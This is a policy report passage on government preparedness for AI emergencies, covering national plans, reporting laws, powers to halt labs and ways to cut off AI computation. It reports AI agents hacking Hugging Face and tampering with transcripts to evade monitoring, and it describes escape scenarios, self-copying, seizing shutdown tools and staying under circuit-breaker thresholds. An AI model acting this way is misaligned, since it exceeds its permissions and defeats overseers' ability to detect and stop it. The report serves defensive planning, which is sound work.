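- **Applicable (A):** whether the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- **Deployable (D):** whether a competent government could improvise it in time.
- **Necessary (N):** whether the response would fail without it.
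- **Effectiveness (E):** from 1, no noticeable difference, to 3, a change in the course of the crisis.
- **Externalities (X):** from 1, only money and effort, to 3, harm that lasts for years or affects people whom the crisis hardly threatened.

Each scenario also has a severity rating (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human survival. A decision rule then uses the ratings to prioritize capabilities, scoring each capability by the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's condition.

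| Rule | Condition | What a government would be looking for |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Anything that helps without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Only what changes the outcome |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Help that costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = yes, E ≥ 2 | Help that has no substitute |
| Worst-case | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, but only for threats to human survival |

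### One scenario worked through

Suppose an unreleased research system, which has already helped build several better versions of itself, escapes on Monday by copying itself to rented cloud computers. The lab notices on Wednesday and tells the government. By Saturday, copies are running in four countries, and the following week they disrupt hospitals throughout one of those countries. Mengesha and colleagues mention such an escape as an example, but the details and ratings here are invented.

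This is a loss-of-control scenario with concentrated access, tangible harm and self-improvement. Its severity is 1 because it disrupts essential services in one country. The table shows ratings for four possible responses.

| Capability | A | D | N | E | X | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the cloud computers running the copies | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | No-regret, decisive-only, load-bearing |
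| Put one agency in charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 | No-regret, do-no-harm, load-bearing |
| Warn hospitals and the public | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 | No-regret |
| Withdraw models already on sale | No | – | – | – | – | None |

The last row is blank after the first answer because the escaped model was never for sale. Cutting off the computers gets a 2 for externalities because it could also disconnect other customers.

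The "No" under D in the first row depends on timing. The government needs the cut-off from Monday but can't know this until Wednesday, so raters judge how well the cut-off would work as of Wednesday. By Saturday it would work much less well, because the copies will have spread abroad. Raters therefore ask whether an unprepared government could find the right computers, reach the cloud company and establish its authority by Friday. If it couldn't, it has to prepare the cut-off capability before any crisis.

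This scenario adds one to the first capability's count under three of the rules. If the escape threatened human survival, S would be 3, and the first two capabilities would also satisfy the worst-case rule. Planners repeat this for every scenario and compare the totals.

### What the pilot found

Rating all 65 capabilities for 28 scenarios would require 1,820 ratings, even with one rater for each. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues covered only 13 capabilities and rated each at most twice. They did the rating themselves, without a panel of outside experts, and they say they don't hold strongly to the results.

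Loss of control looked hardest to manage. Some of these scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If 12 capabilities each had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 28% of the time. At 99% each, the chance would be 89%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real capabilities would often fail together, for example when one agency was short of staff. But they show why a government that had prepared half the list might be little better off than one that had prepared nothing.

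A government would also struggle to improvise a response. In loss-of-control scenarios, 62% of the ratings were for something a government would need but couldn't arrange in time without preparation. The figure was 36% for cyber scenarios, where existing agencies could handle more of the response. But nobody has responded to a real loss-of-control escape, so ratings of what would work are informed guesses.

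The method identifies what a government should be able to do, but it doesn't specify when to act or assess what any real government can do now. The four classes also leave out sudden job losses.

### What China has prepared

Of the three countries considered here, China has included AI most explicitly in its general emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The plan calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" in all these areas.

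TC260, a national standards committee, published a more detailed guide as a draft in December 2024 and in final form in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents involving generative AI into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and into four levels of severity. It follows the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Under the guide, companies that provide AI services should prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly in an emergency and assess their response afterwards.

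This gives China an established procedure and a common vocabulary, but the guide is for companies that provide a service. A lab's internal research agents might never be part of a service, so it is unclear how much of the guide would apply to them. Zhang and colleagues say that China's current measures primarily target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and safety policies that commit each developer to precautions when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. These policies would strengthen the first two phases, but China would still need to work out how to contain an escaped model.

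### What the UK has prepared

The UK government's risk register treats AI mainly as a chronic risk that makes other problems worse over time, rather than as a possible sudden emergency. The risk assessment behind the register looks only two years ahead and leaves out emerging risks that officials judge less likely than one in 100,000 a year. A danger expected in three years would therefore stay out of the assessment for another year, even if the defences took longer than two years to build.

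A second process, the National Capabilities Assessment, tests what the government can do in a crisis. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the UK's response capabilities, and a separate team looked for weaknesses in the assessment for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues consider it the only existing way for the UK to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. However, it lacks a set of AI scenarios, and no department is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require.

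The UK also published five possible worlds for 2030, partly to help officials think about AI. In a first attempt to match the pilot's library of scenarios to these worlds, every scenario fitted at least two. The government could therefore use such scenarios to test its capabilities without first deciding which world it expects.

### What the United States has prepared

In October 2026 President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members AP lists are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

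*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. These tasks concern policy and coordination, so the task force isn't yet an emergency response team. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has called on the White House to set clear roles.

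Two senators, one from each party, wrote to Clayton in October to ask for a comprehensive national strategy on AI safety and cyberdefence. They wrote again on 18 November to warn that defences weren't keeping pace with AI-enabled threats, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Recent failures had affected air travel, banking and Microsoft's services. The homeland security chief blamed ageing computer systems, not cyberattacks. Officials will face the same uncertainty about the cause at the start of an AI emergency, because the first sign may look like an ordinary breakdown.

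The administration is also working with industry. 72news.ru (2026), summarising an Axios report, mentions an alliance to protect critical infrastructure under Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and a new national cyber director. According to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), the government said on 2 December that it was bringing together AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and infrastructure operators to strengthen their systems, and that advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

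### The plan for a "black-level" cyberattack

In November, news reports described a US plan for a "black-level" cyberattack. *ΗΠΑ*, enikos.gr's Greek account of a Newsweek article, identifies the plan as the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan. Black is level 5, the highest of six severity levels, and is for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or people's lives. Level 0, white, is for unconfirmed or minor incidents.

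The latest version of the plan is CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024). The plan's full arrangements normally begin at severity level 3 (orange), when an incident is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, though some may begin at level 2.

Under the draft, CISA helps victims protect their systems, the Justice Department and FBI investigate the attackers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. A private company normally runs its own recovery. A group led from the White House handles policy and public communication, and the agencies form another group for each serious incident to coordinate their work.

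This is much closer to a working emergency plan than anything the new task force has announced. But CISA says the plan isn't a step-by-step manual. It covers only the cyber side of an emergency, and participation is voluntary outside the federal government. The update's status is also uncertain. CISA (2024) accepted public comments until 14 February 2025, and the November report still described the text as a draft.

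The plan would fit some AI emergencies better than others. The attack on Hugging Face was a cyber incident, and the plan's arrangements for helping a victim could have been useful. But the FBI would have been looking for an AI system whose owner didn't yet know the system was responsible. Finding that owner quickly would have mattered more than building a criminal case. A capability jump inside a lab wouldn't count as a cyber incident if it put no computers or data in danger.

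### Lost control, lost jobs and international conflict

Chan and colleagues want governments to plan for loss of control, sudden job losses and geopolitical instability. One office could monitor all three crises, but each needs a different agency to lead the response.

When people lose control of an AI system, someone has to find and stop it, perhaps within hours. A cyber defence agency is a natural choice to lead the response, working with the lab and the companies whose computers the system is using. Health or energy officials would join if the system had damaged hospitals or power supplies.

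AI systems could cause sudden job losses while working exactly as their owners intended, leaving governments with nothing to contain. Labour and finance ministries would watch redundancies and benefit claims. They would first decide how much support to offer and how to pay it to many new claimants. If many people stopped repaying loans, central banks would have to act too. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that the Financial Stability Board, an international body, already has crisis arrangements that governments could extend to financial shocks caused by AI.

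Geopolitical instability could begin before anyone has built a dangerous AI system. Wasil and colleagues describe a rival state that fears an American AI project will undermine its nuclear deterrent, and a conflict over Taiwan because of its importance to chipmaking. Foreign and defence ministries would have to lead, while intelligence agencies tried to find out what the rival believes. The ministries would also need a way to talk to that government before the crisis began.

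A good response to one crisis can make another worse. If a model had escaped, a government would want to warn other countries, since copies might be running on their computers. But if it was close to conflict with one of them, it might prefer to hide the model's existence. A sudden halt at a leading lab could also make a rival suspect that the military had taken over the research.

The report that the American task force commissioned leaves out job losses and conflict between states, and AP's list of the task force's members includes nobody from the Labor, Treasury or State Departments.

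### Whether detailed plans are worth making

Planners could spend years on a detailed plan for an AI crisis that never comes or takes an unexpected form. A plan based on one generation of models may be out of date when the next appears. A poor plan can also do harm if officials keep following it when it no longer fits the situation, or if they assume they are ready because they have a plan.

The usual reply is to build capabilities that help in many different crises. In the pilot, getting institutions to act and working with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking that it has working contacts with labs, suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 as cases in which governments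 built such networks only after the crisis had begun. Chatham House also favours ready-made procedures that existing organisations can use without waiting for a new treaty.

General capabilities such as good coordination help in almost every scenario but seldom stop a crisis by themselves. Under the decisive-only rule, getting institutions to act scored 0.04, or about one of the 28 scenarios, while containing a model already in use scored 0.32, or about nine.

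CISA's October 2026 strategy gives less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrates on infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. The agency has a practical reason to be selective, since workforce reductions have affected roughly a third of its staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). The strategy doesn't identify which services will lose resources, so it could weaken help that an AI emergency would require.

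Protecting the most important infrastructure doesn't require an exact forecast. A power grid that recovers quickly is useful whether a hostile state, an escaped model or a storm caused the outage. CISA's approach could help in an AI crisis that nobody predicted, provided the agency doesn't choose what to protect based only on the threats it already knows about.

Detailed planning makes most sense for containment, where a few days' delay could be decisive and a government is unlikely to improvise well. In the pilot, the capabilities that only the most extreme scenarios required all involved containing models, their use, the computing hardware they run on and other infrastructure. That list is short, and much of it would be useful even if the escaped system were nothing like the one the planners had imagined. A fuller study with outside experts could change the list, but governments can decide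 which agency should respond when a lab calls for help without waiting for that study.

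## Reporting duties and the legal power to order a stop

A national plan works only if officials learn of the danger in time and have the authority to act. In the invented example, the government learned of the unexpected test score within a day because the lab chose to send a note. None of the main reporting laws would clearly have required that note, and hardly anyone outside the lab would clearly have had the legal power to order the lab to stop.

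### What labs must report and how soon

California enacted SB 53, the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses much of the same wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from the start of the training run. All of these developers must report serious incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send regular summaries about internal use.

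The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A code of practice details how labs that sign it will comply.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Imminent danger to life | Information about internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab sets |
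| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe an incident has happened | 24 hours | A summary every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No separate deadline | A general description of the lab's safety process |

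The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the lab discovers the incident. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin once the lab knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the lab can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

New York's and California's reporting deadlines would not have made much difference after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Even if the attack had counted as an incident under both laws, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York and 4 August in California. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. New York's wording might have helped a little, because a regulator could argue that earlier alarms had already given OpenAI enough information to trigger the deadline.

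The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services or to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Neither state's reporting rules require a lab to notify an organisation whose systems the lab's agents broke into, but the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 recommends doing so.

The computing threshold could also become outdated. If training efficiency improved tenfold in a year, a developer could then match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a tenth of the computing, and fall outside both laws. The largest labs would probably stay covered, since they tend to use such gains to train bigger models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

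### What counts as an incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". New York uses the same four:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
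- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

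Three of the four kinds require that someone has already been harmed. If a thief copied a complete set of weights, the lab would have no duty under the first definition to report it until somebody was hurt. The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The European code is much stricter, since its five-day deadline covers both the theft of weights and cases where models copy themselves out.

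Only the fourth kind can apply before any harm occurs, and its application is open to dispute. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face incident, but Chan and colleagues note that the agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. A regulator could call that deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, in a test designed to provoke hacking but not deception. OpenAI could reply that breaking into one company's servers did not materially raise the risk of 50 deaths. The Hugging Face incident, the best-known control incident of 2026, might therefore not have been reportable under either state's law.

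### A capability jump before any harm

If a model scores far above its forecast and breaks no rules, none of the four definitions applies, and the states would receive only the regular summary about internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how well such rules cover models that a lab uses but doesn't release, and finds problems with every rule it examines.

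Large developers in both states must explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word, which could refer to the number of agents, the hours they run or how much the lab relies on their work. A lab could run 50 research agents on a new model, then 500, then 5,000, with no clear point at which extensive use began.

Labs also decide when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a lab assesses in January and then adjusts every day throughout February. By March its abilities could be quite different, although no single adjustment looked important. The next summary might reveal the change, but the state receives only the lab's account, without the underlying data or an independent way to check it.

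If the jump came just after the lab submitted a summary, the state might not hear about it for three months. At ten times today's pace, the lab would make two and a half years' worth of progress in that time. The duty also covers only a summary of "any assessment" the lab has made, so the state could learn nothing if the lab had not yet assessed the new model.

European law seems to reach further. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU for its own use. An explanatory note at the start of the Act, called a recital, extends this to the general-purpose model inside such a system. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that a lab speeding up its commercial model development shouldn't qualify for the exemption. These interpretations are untested, and a lab that kept its research agents outside the EU could contest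 them.

The code also requires labs to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, for example because it has new tools. This requirement comes closest to covering a capability jump, but the lab judges whether a change is material. The code ties the most detailed reports to placing a model on the market, so for a model that stays inside the lab, European officials would mainly see a general description of the lab's safety process.

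This is hard to fix by letting officials request information, as a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, shows. The bill, introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and weights. But officials would first have to know that a model existed and which company had it, and they would have few clues if the model was internal. Kwon and Casper contrast this with drug regulation, in which companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

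New York requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and three contact people before developing or operating a covered model in the state. Officials will therefore know which companies to call, but not which models those companies are running.

New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. It could require a report within 72 hours when a model exceeded the lab's own forecast by a stated margin. The law's list of examples is explicitly not exhaustive, which weakens the objection a lab might raise that the examples concern incidents, plans and safety frameworks. Such a rule would cover a capability jump with little added burden, provided it didn't reward labs for making vague forecasts. Chan and colleagues propose a broader duty to report standard measures of research automation.

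### Who could order a lab to stop

Some officials clearly have the power to stop certain activities, because a law names both the official and the action. In other cases the power is only arguable, because the official would have to rely on broad wording written without AI in mind, and the lab could challenge the order in court.

The European Commission has the clearest power over released models. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows it to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

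Stopping training or internal use is harder under this article, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model on the market. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, and it could argue that only a pause would work. It would first need an evaluation that raised a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole EU. Officials may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making the request. The company also has procedural rights, set out in a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This process is reasonable for a product on sale but slow for an emergency. An American lab could also dispute the Commission's authority over computers in the United States.

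The US president has broad emergency powers, none of which clearly covers a halt to AI research. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence orders first and allocate materials and facilities for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make labs share safety test results before releasing certain models, and President Trump repealed that order in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Biden's use of the Act is a precedent for obtaining information. A president might also claim the power to reassign a lab's chips to defence work, which would indirectly stop a training run. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, so an emergency plan can't assume those powers will be available.

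Another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests when a threat comes largely from abroad. It applies more clearly to another country stealing weights than to an American lab training its own model. Courts may also read presidential power narrowly. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

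The Trump administration has mostly avoided compelling AI labs to act. A June 2026 order invites labs to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order rules out using this scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) says that any regulation would have to come from Congress.

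The White House Accord of September 2026, which six technology companies signed, is voluntary too, so a lab that broke it would not be breaking the law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced the Accord and a new executive order, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The task force and the incident guidance that followed in October can't compel a lab to stop either.

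State regulators can impose penalties, but the two reporting laws don't give them a direct power to halt research. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest such developer earns $1 million in less than a day. Operating without the required statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. New York could argue that a court should stop a lab from operating without a statement, but the lab could end the dispute by filing one, however dangerous its model was.

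Governors could take more drastic action by declaring an emergency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. These laws often let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property, which might include a data centre. But it is doubtful that a test score counts as a threat to life. A governor's authority also ends at the state border, so California's governor couldn't seize a data centre in Texas, even if the lab training models there had offices in California.

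| Who | Stop sales or public access | Stop training or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own leaders | Clear | Clear |
| European Commission | Clear within the EU market | Arguable, as a measure to reduce a risk |
| US president | Arguable under emergency or defence-production law | Arguable on the same basis |
| State governors | Arguable, depending on the state | Arguable, depending on the state |
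| State regulators under SB 53 and RAISE | No direct power; penalties only | No direct power; penalties only |

A state attorney general could also ask a court for an emergency order, which a judge can grant within days. But the state would need to show that the lab had broken a legal duty or was about to, and a lab doesn't break one merely by training a model that turns out much better than expected.

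### Proposals for new powers

The federal bill would forbid companies to deploy a model unless they had complied with its evaluation programme. It defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a model used only inside the company. A developer could refuse to cooperate for years, and Kwon and Casper think officials might find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

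Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could go further by making continued research conditional on adequate safety measures, or by limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period. Such a limit would apply directly to a capability jump, but officials would have to measure the rate of improvement reliably, which METR and Anthropic have struggled to do.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the ability to "pace" automated research through international coordination. In response to their letter, the Institute for Progress proposes that the government identify the research activities most likely to be dangerous and set a threshold for each. When a lab crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move staff and computing into safety work or into making existing AI more widely useful. This would preserve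 more of AI's benefits than a complete stop. But incentives take time to change a company's plans, so they would be of little use in the first 48 hours of an emergency.

### Limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute worries that fear of AI will make officials too ready to claim emergency powers. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46% considered this significantly or moderately likely. Under that much public pressure, a governor might use every available power when one would be enough.

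Cato's October 2026 article recommends an objective trigger. A governor would need verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a lab's warning that nobody else had examined.

The declaration would then lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Even if approved, it would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would require new evidence and a new vote. Legislatures would list the powers available in an AI emergency and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

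These limits would slow an emergency response less than they might seem to, because a halt would already be in effect during the 14 days and the dangerous research would stay paused during the wait for the legislature. The trigger is more of a problem, because Cato's example is an AI system disrupting the power grid, and a trigger written around such events would come too late for a capability jump inside a lab. An independent finding can also take a long time. METR's investigation took 11 weeks.

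A better trigger for this purpose would be a model exceeding a published capability threshold, as confirmed by assessors already working inside the lab. The law could allow a freeze of, say, 72 hours while they checked the result, and the freeze would then end unless they had confirmed it. A power to pause one named training run would also remove the need to commandeer a whole data centre.

Cato's objections mostly concern overreaction, but Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also use a halt to hold back every lab except a favoured one. Officials might set the threshold just above the favoured lab's latest model, secretly exempt that lab, or investigate only its competitors. The favoured lab could then pull far ahead while the other labs obeyed the law.

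To prevent this, the same threshold would have to apply to every lab, with published reasons for any exemption and a quick appeal to a court. It would also have to cover the government's own projects. California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk both exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." A halt power with the same exclusion could exempt the lab working most closely with the military.

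Not creating the power also carries risks, because a government without it would still face demands to act after a disaster and would probably turn to the broadest law available. The Institute for Progress expects that measures adopted under such pressure could be badly thought out or even draconian. Its example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also prevent people from using new computing to solve other problems.

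The COVID-19 pandemic supports writing the rules for emergency powers early. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a law that had allowed the governor to extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, and Cato thinks this timing made the reforms needlessly partisan.

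Michigan, however, had defined that power in a 1945 law, long before the crisis, and had set no time limit. An AI law written in advance could be just as loose. It would be better than improvising only if legislators included the trigger, the expiry date and the right of appeal from the start, before they know which company the first order will affect.

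## Stopping AI computation from outside the lab

A legal order doesn't stop a training run until someone switches off the right computers. If the lab's leaders refuse, or AI agents have taken over the lab's shutdown tools, outsiders have to do it. These could be the companies that run the data centre, rent out the computers, carry the internet traffic or supply the electricity.

The table lists their options from narrowest to broadest. The speeds are rough estimates, not measurements, of how long each step would take once the people in charge had agreed to it and had the legal authority.

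| Measure | Who acts | Speed | What it disrupts | When it no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one workload | Data-centre operator | Minutes | One training run or group of agents | The system is also running in other jobs |
| Suspend a customer's account | Cloud company | Minutes to hours | Everything the customer runs there | The system has other accounts or stolen hardware |
| Disconnect a data centre | Operator and network companies | Hours | Online services for every customer in the building | Copies are running elsewhere |
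| Divide national networks | Governments and network companies | Hours if prepared, otherwise days or longer | Payments, deliveries and communications | Copies are running on both sides of the divide |
| Cut power | Operator for one site, grid companies for a region | Minutes for a site, hours for a region | One building, or a region's hospitals and water supply | Copies have backup power or are running elsewhere |

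### From one workload to the power grid

A large cluster runs many jobs at once, and scheduling software assigns chips to each. The operator can use this software to pause one job while the others keep running. The lab loses little progress if it has saved a recent checkpoint. Chan and colleagues want governments to agree on such procedures with operators in advance.

However, the operator may not know which job to stop. A lab that rents a whole cluster often runs its own scheduling software, so the operator sees only that the chips are busy. An up-to-date list of jobs and machines, kept outside the lab, would let the operator identify the job. If the lab owns the data centre, there is no separate operator, and the first outsiders able to act may be the network and power companies.

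Suspending an account is cruder but requires less knowledge. The cloud company blocks the customer's logins and stops every machine the customer rents. It should keep the stored data, which investigators will need. The side effects depend on whose account it is. If an escaped system were using a hospital's stolen login, suspending the account could also shut down the hospital's records system.

Disconnecting a data centre stops agents from sending commands or copies out, but the computers inside keep running. Agents could still damage files or continue training a successor. Staff who manage the computers remotely would lose access, so the operator needs people in the building who can shut them down by hand.

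Cutting the power to a data centre stops the computation itself, but the operator has to switch off the backup batteries and generators too. If a grid company cut the supply from outside, the data centre might keep running for hours or days while its neighbours lost power.

### Known clusters and hidden copies

Stopping the computation is fairly easy if the system is on one known cluster and people still control the switches. Once copies are running on rented or stolen hardware, someone has to find them first.

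The system could spread faster than people could act. At 1 gigabit per second, sending out a reduced copy of 100 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes, so nine copies could get out in sequence if disconnecting the system took two hours. A strict limit on outgoing data would therefore help outsiders as well as the lab.

Searchers would have some clues, because a large model needs specialised chips. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them and the reduced copy needs two. Cloud companies could check who had recently started renting that many. Chips used through a hijacked account are harder to spot because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find every version of one model family on its own computers.

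The search also has to find nearly every copy. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and responders remove 99% of them. If the remaining ten can double their number every day, there will be more than 1,000 again within a week.

Shutting down a commercially released model requires several companies to act in many data centers, even if no copy has escaped. Wide distribution also affects security. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could protect the weights of a model running on three large cloud services from a hostile state, but he gives an internal model "at least some chance".

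### Severity classes and two kinds of lost control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) provides the most developed scheme for choosing between these measures. The scheme covers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This threshold is much higher than the one in the federal definition of a control incident.

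Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works against the people trying to control it, from accidental loss of control, which requires no such intent. For example, thousands of agents might compete for electricity or money and react to each other so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene.

The scheme then has three classes, which depend on how much disruption the incident justifies.

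| Class | Disruption justified | Adversarial response | Accidental response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant limits on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant limits | Dividing or closing networks, denying access to computing, international action | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, divided national networks, emergency limits on computing |
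| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Closing down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

Pausing a workload, suspending an account and closing a single data centre would usually fall within Class 0. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three. Officials may therefore have little use for a measure designed for a handful of sites.

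A class of measures becomes justified when the incident's damage, including expected future damage, is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. This comparison helps prevent overreaction, but officials who counted only past damage would act too late. Suppose dividing a country's networks would cost $50 billion, and an escaped system has done $1 billion of damage so far but has a 10% chance of doing another $2 trillion. The expected future damage is $200 billion, four times the cost of dividing the networks. But if dividing them had only a 20% chance of stopping the system, the expected saving would be $40 billion, which is less than the cost.

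Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research sort cases by outcome instead, based on how many people they harm, how badly, and how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their lowest degree, deviation, covers limited harm that is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage but can still be contained, and strict loss of control ends in human extinction. These degrees help planners decide which risks to prioritise, but officials won't yet know the outcome during an emergency, so a scale based on possible responses is easier to use then.

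### Market halts and reactor shutdowns

For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that act automatically at a preset threshold and that people can quickly reset. For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher recommends that officials take increasingly severe steps, each requiring more senior approval, and keep every step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

One model for the circuit-breaker is the stock market's trading halt. US exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7% in a day. This is a good comparison for agents caught in a feedback loop, because each trading program may be working as designed and a short pause gives people time to understand what is happening.

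But a market halt relies on a public index and on a few exchanges that can stop nearly all trading. No index measures whether the world's AI agents are out of control, and the agents run on computers with many different owners. The comparison therefore works much better for a single cluster or cloud company than for the whole internet. An adversarial system that knew the threshold could also avoid triggering a circuit-breaker by staying just below it. Another accidental case in the scheme is a society that slowly becomes too dependent on AI to switch it off. A circuit-breaker may not help there, because there may be no sudden change to trigger it.

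The second model is the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, known as a SCRAM. Control rods move into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods up, so the rods drop if the power fails. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit-breakers to fail safe in the same way, by disconnecting the system if the breaker stops working or someone tampers with it. OpenAI's Control Room already does something similar for its most advanced research models. Disconnecting by default suits a research cluster, which can stand idle for a day, but it would be dangerous for an AI system that a hospital relied on.

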